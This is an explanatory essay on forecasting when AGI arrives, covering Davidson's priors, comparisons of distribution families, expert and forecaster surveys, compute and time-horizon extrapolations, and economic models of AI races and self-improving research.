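Waiting to see whether AGI arrives is a much weaker test of these priors. Given no AGI by the end of 2020, Laplace's rule gave a 93% chance of none by the end of 2025, while a first-trial probability of 1/300 gave a 98.6% chance. Five years without AGI would therefore shift the odds between the two by only about 6%, even though Laplace's rule gives nearly five times as high a chance of AGI by 2036.

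## Whether the choice of distribution changes the AGI forecast

Davidson's calendar-year model gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. It uses a beta-geometric distribution, which is almost the same as a Lomax distribution when the trials are short. He claims that any other reasonable distribution, with similarly chosen inputs, would change his answer by less than a factor of two. This claim holds up well for the 4% estimate, but it fails for someone who expected AGI within a few decades of 1956, and it is doubtful when trials are measured in researcher-years.

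### Why the family might not matter

With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the probability, as judged in 1956, that AGI arrives in exactly the nth year of research is about 299/(299 + n)². It falls from 0.33% in the first year to 0.23% in year 65 and 0.21% in year 80. The probabilities for years 65 to 80 add up to 3.5%. Dividing this by the 82% chance of reaching the end of 2020 without AGI gives the forecast of 4.2%.

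Davidson argues that the height of this curve in those years depends largely on where it starts, how it changes at first and how fast it falls in the tail. The first-trial probability sets the starting height, and the number of virtual successes controls the other two. Someone who switched to another family of distributions but kept the same views about AGI's difficulty, how much to learn from failure and future research effort should get a curve of roughly the same height. To double the forecast while keeping a 25% chance of AGI in the first century, the new curve would have to put well over a quarter of that century's probability into 16 particular years. He thinks nobody in 1956 had grounds for singling out such a period.

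A forecaster can choose at most two of the three features freely, though, because the probabilities must add up to one. Fewer virtual successes make the curve fall faster at first but more slowly in the tail. Davidson acknowledges this and describes his argument as "not water-tight". He spent most of his time working inside the framework and looked only briefly at distributions it can't reproduce.

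### Curves that fall more slowly

In his own numerical test, he keeps the first-trial probability fixed and slows the decline. As the number of virtual successes grows, the beta-geometric approaches a geometric distribution, the discrete-trial version of the exponential. A uniform distribution goes further and gives every year the same unconditional probability. The first four columns below are from his table, and the last is a correction.

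| First-trial probability | One virtual success | Geometric | Uniform, as published | Uniform, given no AGI by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 15% | 16% | 44% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 6.8% |
| 1/500 | 2.8% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% |

The published figures for the uniform distribution are 16 times the yearly probability. They give the chance, as judged in 1956, that AGI arrives between 2020 and 2036, although Davidson describes the whole table as conditional on no AGI by 2020. If each year has a 1% share of the probability, 64 years without AGI leave 36 years in which it can arrive, and 16 of those fall before 2037. The conditional chance is therefore 16/36, or 44%.

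At 1/300 the corrected figure is 1.6 times his estimate, so his claim still holds. At 1/100 it is five times his estimate. He can still reply that this distribution is unreasonable because it makes AGI certain by 2056, and that he recommends uniform distributions only to people who have some reason to believe in a latest date. But the comparison no longer supports his conclusion that a slower decline makes little difference even at 1/100.

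### Seven families on equal terms

Holding the first-trial probability fixed is also a slightly odd test, because it lets the chance of AGI in the first century differ between families. A fairer test gives every family the same chance of success over some long period, as the next table does twice. Its figures are calculated from the survival functions given earlier, not taken from Davidson. They treat time as continuous from 1956, with 64 years of failure so far and a forecast covering the next 16 years.

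| Family | Chance of AGI by 2036, if the first 100 years had a 25% chance | The same, if the first 50 years had a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4.5% | 20% |
| Lomax, shape 1 | 4.2% | 12% |
| Lomax, shape 0.5 | 3.9% | 8.6% |
| Erlang, two stages | 6.1% | 32% |
| Log-normal, log standard deviation 1.5 | 4.8% | 13% |
| Even odds of impossibility, otherwise exponential | 4.1% | Not possible |
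| Log-uniform from year 1 | 1.6% | 6.1% |

To get the Erlang figure in the first column, let x be the hazard of each stage multiplied by 100 years. The chance of no success in the first century must be 75%, so

(1 + x) exp(−x) = 0.75, which gives x = 0.961, or a hazard of 0.961% a year for each stage.

After 64 years, the hazard times the elapsed time is 0.615, so the chance of no success is 1.615 × exp(−0.615) = 87.3%. After 80 years, the chance of no success is 1.769 × exp(−0.769) = 82.0%. If there has been no success in the first 64 years, the chance of success in the next 16 is therefore 1 − 82.0/87.3, or 6.1%.

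In the first column, six of the seven families lie between 3.9% and 6.1%. The forecaster expected AGI to take far longer than 64 years, so the years up to 2036 are still in the early part of every curve. Every family gives a 25% probability of AGI in the first century, which would be 4% for any 16 years of that century if it were spread evenly. The families differ only in how unevenly they spread that 25%.

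The exception is the log-uniform distribution, which gives the doubling from year 1 to year 2 as much probability as the doubling from year 40 to year 80. Half of its 25% probability falls in the first ten years. A forecaster who thinks success was impossible for the first twenty years can start the distribution at year 20, which raises the chance by 2036 from 1.6% to 4.2%. The 1.6% figure is therefore low because the distribution puts an implausibly high probability on success in the 1950s and 1960s. A similar problem affects Laplace's rule.

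In the second column, the forecaster gave even odds that AGI would arrive by 2006. Under the exponential distribution, its absence by 2020 is only bad luck. Under the Lomax, it is evidence that AGI is hard. Under the two-stage Erlang with known rates, the first stage is very likely complete by 2020, so success looks closer than ever. The resulting probabilities range from 6.1% to 32%. Davidson reports 12% and 8.9% for the two Lomax cases. The second figure is slightly higher than in the table because he rounds the first-trial probability to 1/30.

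His preferred inputs are closer to the first column than the second. Even at the top of his range, where AGI has about a 50% chance of arriving in the first century, the exponential, Lomax and Erlang distributions in the table give between 7.3% and 13.7%, compared with his 8.9%. He regards anything above 1/50, which is roughly the second column, as hard to justify. The wide spread in that column is therefore a reason for people more optimistic than he is to be careful about which distribution they choose.

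In his own researcher-year model, however, the fast growth of AI research makes 64 calendar years of failure equivalent to 159 ordinary years, with 40 more to come by 2036. If the chance of AGI in the first 100 ordinary years stays at 25%, the chance by 2036 is 8.0% with a Lomax distribution of shape 1, 6.3% with a Lomax of shape 0.5, 10.9% with an exponential and 21.6% with a two-stage Erlang. The Erlang figure is 2.7 times the shape-1 Lomax figure, well outside his limit. He could object that he wants to hold the amount of learning fixed, whereas failure provides no information about difficulty under an Erlang distribution with known rates. That is fair, but his claim then covers only families whose forecasts change after failure in roughly the way his own does.

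The first-trial probability affects the calendar-year forecast much more than the choice of distribution family does. Increasing it from 1/1000 to 1/50 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 1.5% to 12%, a factor of eight. Among the six families that match in the first column, that chance varies by a factor of about 1.6.

### Several achievements at once

AGI may require several achievements. One could define it as the ability to drive, teach, consult and do many other jobs, or suppose it needs good memory, good planning and efficient learning. Davidson models this by giving each achievement its own first-trial probability and its own virtual success. In his model, researchers work on all the achievements in parallel, and AGI arrives when the last is complete. He assumes the achievements are independent, so the probability that all are complete is the product of their individual probabilities.

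If AGI requires two achievements, each needs a first-trial probability of about 1/100 to keep a 25% chance of AGI in the first century. The chance that a particular one is complete after t years is t/(99 + t), which is 39.3% by 2020 and 44.7% by 2036. Squaring these gives a 15.4% chance of AGI by 2020 and a 20.0% chance by 2036. Given no AGI by 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore (20.0 − 15.4)/(100 − 15.4), or 5.4%, a little above the 4.2% for a single achievement.

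The next table gives Davidson's results for other cases. Each column starts from a different first-trial probability for a single achievement, and the chance of AGI in the first century is the same throughout the column.

| Achievements needed | Starting from 1/3000 | Starting from 1/1000 | Starting from 1/300 | Starting from 1/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 12% |
| Two | 0.8% | 2.1% | 5.4% | 14% |
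| One hundred | 0.7% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 15% |

Requiring more achievements usually raises the forecast because the total probability for the century stays the same, so probability removed from the early years moves to the later ones. With two achievements, the chance of AGI in the first year is 1/100 squared, or one in 10,000, instead of one in 300. Someone who thinks that needing several achievements makes AGI harder overall should lower the century's total first. Davidson says he had already allowed for this when he chose 1/300.

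The forecast also depends on which period the forecaster holds fixed. Davidson gets a very low forecast by starting from 1/1000, requiring a hundred achievements, and fixing the chance of success in the first 500 years instead of the first 100. With one virtual success for each achievement, the chance of AGI is about 0.5% in the first century. By 2036 it is about 0.1%, compared with 1.5% if only one achievement is required. Changing the family of distributions can therefore change the forecast by a factor of fifteen if the forecaster's firmest belief is about a period of centuries. Davidson thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that AGI is this hard, but reasonable to give the view some weight, so he slightly raises his probability that AGI is impossible.

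In the two-achievement model, the 5.4% is an average over two situations. Given no AGI by 2020, there is a 56% chance that researchers have completed one of the two achievements, in which case the chance of AGI by 2036 is 8.9%, and a 44% chance that they have completed neither, in which case it is 0.8%. A forecaster who could tell which situation applied would learn more from that than from any comparison of distribution families, but Davidson's method leaves such judgements out.

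He does calculate what they would imply under Laplace's rule. If one achievement remains after 64 years of failure, its chance of completion by 2036 is 20%. If two remain, the chance of completing both is 4%, and with three it is 0.8%. The figures for 2120 are proportionally much closer together, at 61%, 37% and 22%. The number of achievements on the original list makes no difference. If researchers had completed 997 out of a thousand, the chance of completing the last three by 2036 would still be 0.8%, because the model assumes the achievements are independent and so the 997 successes don't raise the estimate for the rest.

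The independence of the achievements is the weakest assumption in the model. If one method could deliver most of them, they would succeed or fail more or less together, and the calculation would reduce to the one-achievement case. Davidson grants that full independence is unrealistic but notes that a parallel model improves on the original if even two achievements are roughly independent.

### One achievement after another

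Researchers may instead have to finish one step before they can begin the next. Davidson simulated such a model, again with each step's difficulty unknown and independent of the others. The chance of AGI stays low for longer than in the parallel model and then rises further. With ten steps, the yearly chance overtakes that of the original model after about 50 years, and the two then stay within a factor of about two of each other.

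The forecasts agree because the forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain. After 50 years without AGI, there might be one step left or nine. That uncertainty keeps the yearly chance of AGI from being either negligible or very high.

The agreement disappears if there are many steps and their rates are known. Suppose that each step has the same known hazard and that the first century again has a 25% chance of success. Two steps give a 6.1% chance of AGI by 2036, and ten give 6.9%. A hundred steps give 0.3%, because so many steps make the total wait predictable, nearly always between about 85 and 130 years. That model would have treated 2020 to 2036 as too early for AGI, which is the kind of confidence Davidson rejects. If the first 50 years instead have a 50% chance of success, ten steps give a 73% chance by 2036, because AGI would be well overdue by then.

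These calculations support his claim when people are unsure about both the number of steps and the speed of each. They also show how much the claim depends on that uncertainty. Anyone with a detailed, trustworthy plan for building AGI should expect a forecast quite different from his.

### The possibility that AGI is impossible

A forecaster can also set aside some probability for AGI being impossible. Davidson tried 20%, with the other 80% on his calendar-year model.

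| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, no weight on impossibility | AGI by 2036, 20% initial weight | Weight on impossibility after 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 23% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.9% | 37% |
| 1/20 | 16% | 7.7% | 52% |
| 1/10 | 18% | 5.9% | 67% |

The forecast in the third column never gets above about 8%, because failure shifts more weight to impossibility when the first-trial probability is high.

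With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast drops from 4.2% to 3.2% mostly because assigning a 20% probability to AGI being impossible lowers the chance of AGI from the start. The chance in the first century, for example, falls from 25% to 20%. Someone who trusts the 25% figure should raise the first-trial probability to restore it, as Davidson suggests in a footnote. The forecast is then 4.0%, close to the original 4.2%. For the same reason, the forecast in the comparison of families is 4.1% with a 50% probability of impossibility.

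The odds that AGI is impossible matter much more in the long run. An exponential distribution that gives AGI a 25% chance in the first century makes it almost certain within two thousand years, but with even odds that AGI is impossible, its total probability can never exceed 50%. The family with even odds of impossibility therefore has no entry in the other column of the comparison, where a 50% chance within 50 years would use up all the probability that AGI is possible.

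Epoch AI's guide concludes that parallel achievements, the weights on rival models and the chance that AGI is impossible mostly have little effect on the final numbers. This is true for Davidson's central inputs and a date as close as 2036.

### When there is a latest date

Long-tailed distributions work badly if a forecaster has good reason to believe that AGI will arrive by some date or amount of computation. In Davidson's example, somebody is sure that AGI needs at least 10^20 operations and 90% sure that it needs no more than 10^40. If each power of ten counts as a trial and there is one virtual success, the fitted distribution gives AGI more than a 50% chance by 10^23 operations. The tail falls so slowly that leaving only 10% of the probability beyond 10^40 requires putting much of the rest near the lower limit.

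More confidence in the upper limit makes this worse. If the person is 95% confident in it instead of 90%, the distribution gives about a 50% chance of AGI by 10^21 operations and about 75% by 10^23. The forecast changes most at the lower limit, even though the person has become surer only about the upper one.

A log-uniform distribution avoids the problem. With 90% of the probability spread evenly over the twenty powers of ten, each gets 4.5%, and the chance reaches 50% at about 10^31 operations. Davidson uses a log-uniform distribution as an alternative to his evolution benchmark. He spreads 80% of the probability evenly between 10^21 and 10^41 operations and puts the rest above that, so each power of ten starts with 4%. Ruling out the 2.7 powers of ten covered by 2020 without producing AGI raises this to about 4.5%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 15% if computation grows by another 3.3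 powers of ten, and 28% if it grows by 6.3.

Under the higher growth assumption, his long-tailed version of the same benchmark gives 22%. The two forecasts are within a factor of two of each other, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the distribution family, because the long-tailed version gives only a 50% chance by 10^41 operations.

A log-normal distribution, which Davidson mentions but doesn't model, would also suit a forecaster who has an end-point in mind. It has no abrupt cutoffs, so the forecast doesn't jump to certainty just before the end-point.

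A normal distribution over the number of years is harder to defend. Its tail shrinks so fast that the chance of success in the next year keeps rising as the years of failure accumulate. Suppose the wait has a mean of 100 years and a standard deviation of 30. After 100 years without AGI, the chance of success in the next year is 2.7%. After 200 years it is 11%, and after 500 years 36%. After five centuries of failure, it would be more sensible to conclude that the original estimate was wrong, but the distribution doesn't allow for that because it treats the mean and standard deviation as known. Davidson credits Fallenstein and Mennen with this point.

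According to *New Paper*, a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research group, Fallenstein and Mennen try to predict an event that comes before AGI, when people first have a clear idea of how much more progress it needs. They compare this event to a plane starting to taxi to the runway, and they argue for a Pareto distribution for the time until it happens. The distribution's long tail then applies only until somebody can name an end-point, after which a forecaster should switch to a distribution that uses it.

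### Updating the weights on rival models

A forecaster who averages several of these models has to revise the weight on each model as failures accumulate, as Davidson does for his central estimate. He at first thought this was optional, and that fixed weights might even be better, until he worked through examples like the following.

Alex thinks a button is equally likely to be working, in which case each press has a 50% chance of making a sound, or broken, in which case it never makes one. If he never revises those weights, he gives every press a 25% chance of a sound, no matter how many silent presses came before. He then puts the chance of at least one sound in three presses at 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. But he also believes the button has only a 50% chance of working at all. These beliefs contradict each other, so somebody could offer him a set of bets that he would accept and be certain to lose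 money on.

If he revises the weights, one silent press lowers the chance that the button works from one half to one third, and the chance of a sound on the next press to one sixth. A second silent press lowers the chance of a sound on the third to one tenth. Calculated this way, the chance of at least one sound in the three presses is 44%, which is consistent with his doubts about the button.

The same correction can be large for AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. These imply a 12%, 61% and 94% chance, respectively, of no AGI by the end of 2020. Since AGI had not arrived by then, the weights become 7%, 36% and 56%, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%. If the forecaster starts with only 1/100 and 1/1000, equally weighted, the chance falls less, from 5.2% to 4.4%.

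Models that start counting late lose little or no weight because they have had few chances to fail. Davidson paired his calendar-year model with a computation-based one that treats a doubling of computation as equal to a doubling of research. The second model's weight fell from 50% to 23%, and the combined forecast fell from 13% to 8.3%. When he paired the calendar-year model with the evolution benchmark instead, the benchmark's weight rose to 55% and the forecast from 13% to 14%.

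Revising the weights does little to settle which family is right. When the exponential, the two Lomax distributions and the two-stage Erlang are each set to a 50% chance of AGI in the first 50 years, their forecasts for 2036 range from 8.6% to 32%. But they give similar chances, between 37% and 45%, of reaching the end of 2020 without AGI. If all four start with equal weight, revising the weights lowers the average forecast only from 18% to 17%.

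## Expert judgement, measured progress and economic models of AGI's date

Davidson's imaginary forecaster knew how much work had gone into AI research but not what AI systems could do. Most AGI forecasters do take into account what AI systems can do, and the simplest way to use that knowledge is to ask researchers when they expect AGI. Energy economists have been asking experts for forecasts about other technologies long enough that some of the answers can be checked.

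### Experts on the cost of energy

Governments that fund energy research want to know how likely each technology is to become cheap enough, and how much extra money would help. In *Future costs of key low-carbon energy technologies*, Baker, Bosetti and colleagues (2015) put thirteen surveys on a common scale. Experts in these surveys judged the future costs of five technologies and how public research funding might change them.

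An expert's forecast range for a cost implies a probability of meeting a cost target. Suppose an engineer's median forecast for the cost of a battery in 2030 is $100, with an 80% chance that the cost falls between $71 and $140. If the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve, the chance of reaching a $70 target is 9%. If a larger research budget would lower the median to $85, with the same proportional spread, the chance rises to 23%.

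Experts who disagree moderately about the cost can disagree extremely about the chance of meeting the target. With the same spread, an expert whose median is $80 gives the target a 31% chance, and one whose median is $125 gives it about 1%. In *Too Early to Pick Winners* (2016), Anadón argues that disagreement among experts is a reason to diversify research spending. Baker and colleagues suggest consulting a fairly large and varied group of experts and collecting their estimates by more than one method.

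Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked earlier forecasts against actual costs in 2019. Statistical models gave ranges that contained the true cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to it. But nearly all the forecasts from both were too pessimistic. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, the median forecasts were too high for five of six technologies. The summary adds that the researchers don't take their results as evidence that models beat experts in general.

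Wind power also got cheaper much faster than experts had predicted in 2015. In a 2020 survey, experts' cost forecasts for 2050 were about half the 2015 ones, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) write in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that experts are often seriously overconfident, meaning that true values fall outside their ranges too often.

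These results are a reason to widen experts' date ranges for AGI. They are a weaker reason to move those dates earlier, because wind turbines already worked and only had to become cheaper, while nobody knows how much work AGI still requires.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a concept similar to AGI whose definition varies between surveys. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked respondents by what year they thought HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The mean year for a 50% chance was 2081, about four decades later than the median, because some respondents gave very distant dates.

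An Erlang distribution with two stages fits the three medians almost exactly. If each stage starts no earlier than 2013 and has a hazard of 6.2% a year, the 10% point falls in late 2021, the 50% point in 2040 and the 90% point in 2075. On that curve, HLMI had a 19% chance of arriving by 2026 and, if it hadn't arrived by then, a 28% chance of arriving in the next ten years. The respondents' answers imply a hazard that starts low and rises, though they probably didn't have two stages in mind.

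AI Impacts, the research group that also collected the mathematical conjectures, has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. It defines HLMI as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) notes that earlier surveys often used less demanding definitions and so should have produced earlier dates.

AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers to get a full curve, then averages the curves. The gamma distribution here describes the waiting time, not a belief about an unknown rate. With shape 1 it is the exponential distribution, and with shape 2 it is the two-stage Erlang. Whatever the shape, the hazard levels off and success is eventually certain, so no single fitted curve can represent the view that HLMI may be impossible. Averaging makes the tail longer because the optimists' curves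 reach near-certainty first, so the late part of the average depends mostly on the pessimists' curves.

The group's 2023 survey estimated an even chance of HLMI by 2047, and the estimate has since moved to 2042. That five-year shift is small compared with the effect of the question's wording. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the 2023 survey asked a random half of respondents for the years in which the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that in a 2019 survey, people who named years gave timelines 57% shorter than people who named probabilities, so a wait of 40 years in the probability format would be about 17 in the other.

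Changing the question has an even larger effect. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that the 2016 AI Impacts survey produced a median of 45 years for HLMI when it asked about machines doing every task, but 120 years when it asked about the automation of every occupation, although the two questions were meant to be logically equivalent. If both answers came from exponential distributions, the chance of success within 16 years would be 22% for the first and 9% for the second. That gap is wider than those between most families of distributions in the last section, when each gave AGI a 25% chance in its first century. Many respondents evidently have no settled distribution in mind and construct one when they read the question.

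### Panels and forecasting sites

The Forecasting Research Institute put questions about AGI to a standing panel in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as an AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this would happen, the median expert forecast 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) forecast 2047.

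Together, the experts' two answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, although medians from different questions don't combine exactly. The average hazard is then 2.1% a year up to 2050 and 2.2% a year from 2050 to 2100, so an exponential distribution would fit the panel's answers well, with an even chance of AGI by about 2058. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which would be the same mistake energy experts made.

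Volunteer forecasters on Metaculus, a website that keeps a public record of their forecasts, give much earlier dates. In late July 2026 their median forecast for "the first general AI system" was October 2032. That system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and score highly on a broad exam and on programming problems. The median for "weakly general AI" was August 2028. To meet this easier standard, a system must pass a less demanding Turing test, a reading test and a school mathematics exam, and play an old video game.

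If the wait for the harder Metaculus version were exponential, its hazard would be about 11% a year, five times the panel's. Part of the difference comes from the definitions. A system could pass all of the Metaculus tests and still be worse than a good lawyer at law. But Metaculus also requires a robot that can build the car, while the panel's definition doesn't cover physical work, so neither definition includes the other. The forecasters also differ, since anyone interested can join Metaculus.

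### From required computation to a date

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system with the algorithms of 2020, and spread the probability over several estimates from biology. These ranged from about 10^24 operations, based on the human brain, to about 10^41, based on evolution. Cotra gave these two benchmarks, which Davidson also used, weights of 5% and 10%, and put most of the weight on estimates in between, based on training a neural network about as powerful as a brain. Cotra then projected how fast algorithms would improve, how fast computation would get cheaper and how much developers would spend. The median date was about 2050, which Cotra revised to about 2040 in 2022.

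In this approach the hazard depends on the distance to an unknown threshold and the speed of progress towards it. Let x be the logarithm of the computation available so far, adjusted for better algorithms, and let v be the speed at which x rises. If F(x) is the probability that the requirement is at or below x, and f(x) is its density, then

hazard rate = v × f(x) / (1 − F(x)).

Suppose 80% of the prior probability lies above the present level of computation, adjusted for better algorithms, and 4% lies within the next power of ten. The chance of success is then 5% over that power of ten. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by two thirds a year. Together these add about 1.1 powers of ten a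 year, so the hazard, or yearly chance of success, is between 5% and 6%. If both kinds of progress stopped, the hazard would fall to zero, whereas in a model that counts calendar years it would not change.

Researchers can measure the speed v, at least roughly, but not the density f(x) just above the present level. Cotra's biological comparisons provide only loose guidance about that density.

### Extrapolating task horizons

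Recent forecasters often measure what AI systems can do instead of the computation behind them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives each system a set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by how long skilled people need to complete it. It then fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the logarithm of task length. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

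If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait until it reaches a threshold is

wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold / present horizon).

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. AI Futures, a forecasting group, estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours.

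| Threshold | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month of work (167 hours) | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| A year of work (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 21 months | 28 months | 49 months |
| Ten years of work (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 31 months | 41 months | 72 months |

Even great uncertainty about the threshold has a limited effect on the date, because with a doubling every four months, a tenfold higher threshold adds only 13 months. Errors in the present horizon matter even less. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%, and a 20% cut delays every date in the column by about six weeks. The main uncertainties in these forecasts are whether the trend will continue and whether any horizon on such tasks amounts to AGI.

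METR now considers time-horizon readings above 16 hours unreliable, because its task set contains too few tasks long enough for the best systems to fail. The 50% point lies beyond most of the data, so a few results can move it a long way. For example, if the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, a system that solves six of ten 16-hour tasks has a horizon of 26 hours, and one that solves seven has a horizon of 43 hours. At a doubling time of 89 days, that one extra success equals about two months of progress. Better measurement would require many tasks that take people weeks, and METR would have to pay people to do them.

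AI Futures forecasts a series of milestones rather than treating a time horizon as the end-point. The series starts with the Automated Coder, a system that can automate the engineering side of AI research, and leads to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. In a worked example it published in 2026, these two milestones are 18 months apart if developers go at full speed. That figure is a judgement about how much AI will accelerate AI research, and no measurement of time horizons can confirm it yet.

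### Economic models with a random date

Economists who study how people prepare for AGI need a probability distribution over its arrival date, but they usually take it from other sources. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect AI to replace human labour and the wages to go to the AI's owners. In the model, richer households will control more of the AI, so every household saves to become richer than the others.

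In Maresca's model, transformative AI requires an uncertain number of breakthroughs. Each month is a trial that may produce one, and the chance of success has a beta distribution. The wait then follows a negative beta-binomial distribution, which reduces to the beta-geometric if only one breakthrough is needed. Maresca chose the negative beta-binomial because it smooths the forecasts he started from and lets people enter their own views on how many breakthroughs remain and how hard they are. He fitted it to forecasts from Cotra and Metaculus, cut it off after 60 years and assigned the remaining probability to transformative AI never arriving.

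With this distribution, as in the earlier two-stage problem that might be impossible, the hazard can rise at first and then fall. A continuous version with two breakthroughs shows how. Suppose both have the same unknown rate, with a gamma prior of shape 1 and mean 1/β. Averaging the two-stage survival function over that prior gives

S(t) = β(β + 2t)/(β + t)²

hazard rate = 2t/((β + t)(β + 2t)).

The hazard starts at zero, peaks at t = β/√2 and then declines. If β is 20 years, the hazard peaks after 14 years, at 1.7% per year.

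If control over AI is proportional to wealth, the two fitted forecasts lead to very different short-term interest rates. The one-year rate starts at 9.9% with Cotra's forecasts and at 16.3% with those from Metaculus, which give a higher chance of arrival in the next few years. The thirty-year rates are almost the same, at 12.2% and 12.5%. Without competition for control, the one-year rate is about 3% in both cases. But the model also predicts that households will save around 80% of output, which Maresca admits is extreme, so ordinary real-world interest rates would not be good evidence that people expect a late arrival.

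*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) uses a simpler distribution, the geometric, for the wait until a sudden jump in AI productivity that takes income from ordinary investors. The jump has the same probability p in each period. Because p is constant, investors face the same prospects after every year without a jump, which allows a simple formula for share prices. Investors buy AI shares as insurance, because those shares gain when the investors' other income falls. When p is 1% a year, the price-dividend ratio of AI shares is about twice that of other shares.

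AI agents wrote everything in Chen's work except the preface, which warns of minor mathematical errors and says that one proposition is wrong as stated. The share-price formula also relies on an approximation. With the main parameter values, it makes AI shares nearly six times as expensive as others, while the exact calculation gives the factor of two. The 1% is an assumption, and high prices for AI shares don't show that investors expect a singularity at that rate, because those prices might reflect ordinary hopes for profit.

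### A date without chance

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, returns to the patent race but drops the random date. Three laboratories work towards systems that surpass human scientists, starting from the Automated Coder. Each chooses what share x of its computation to spend on making its systems more capable. Their computation doubles every six months whatever they choose, and quadrupling research computation only doubles the speed of progress. If half of all computation goes to research, the period lasts 18 months, a figure that Gan takes from the AI Futures example. For any other share, the length in months is

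T = 12 × log₂(1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^1.5 − 1)).

Halving the share to 25% multiplies the term after the 1 by √2, raising it from 1.83 to 2.59. The base-2 logarithm of 3.59 is 1.84, so T is 22.1 months. Halving the research effort adds only four months to T, because a slower laboratory has more computation by the time it reaches each later stage.

In Loury's race, by contrast, halving every firm's hazard doubles the average wait. In Gan's model, a very long delay requires an extreme cut in research. Gan finds that a common rule, set to maximise the laboratories' joint payoff, would lengthen the period to 69 months. By the formula, the laboratories would then spend about 0.06% of computation on research, less than 1/800 of the original share.

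Gan applies a hazard rate to catastrophe, not to AGI's arrival. At full speed the accumulated hazard is 1.39, which implies a 75% chance of catastrophe. That figure also comes from the AI Futures example, and Gan presents the whole calibration as a scenario. The model shows how AGI's date can respond to laboratories' decisions, but it is precise because it treats the technology as known.

### When AI speeds up its own research

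In a threshold model, faster progress raises the hazard. If AI systems speed up the research that improves them, progress might keep accelerating even without more researchers or more chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration and derive a condition for it:

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1.

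They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, or 6.5 points per unit of its natural logarithm. The condition therefore holds if one more point raises effective research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

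Their estimate of the actual gain starts from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when the gain from AI was unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. To meet the condition, those 16 points would have had to multiply research effort by nearly 12.

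Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though it appears to be strengthening. Their conclusion would reverse under another estimate they list, that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the return to research is 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7% per point, which is below 9%. But they think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would be 4.4% per point, which is too small under either estimate of efficiency growth.

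The laboratories' other figures mostly measure how much they use AI. Cunningham and colleagues report Anthropic's statement that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They also report OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computation devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Neither figure measures how many more discoveries the researchers made.

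The hazard can rise even if the condition fails, because laboratories are still adding staff and chips, and AI adds further help. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the similar point that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification. It also finds that when organisations share improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation is.

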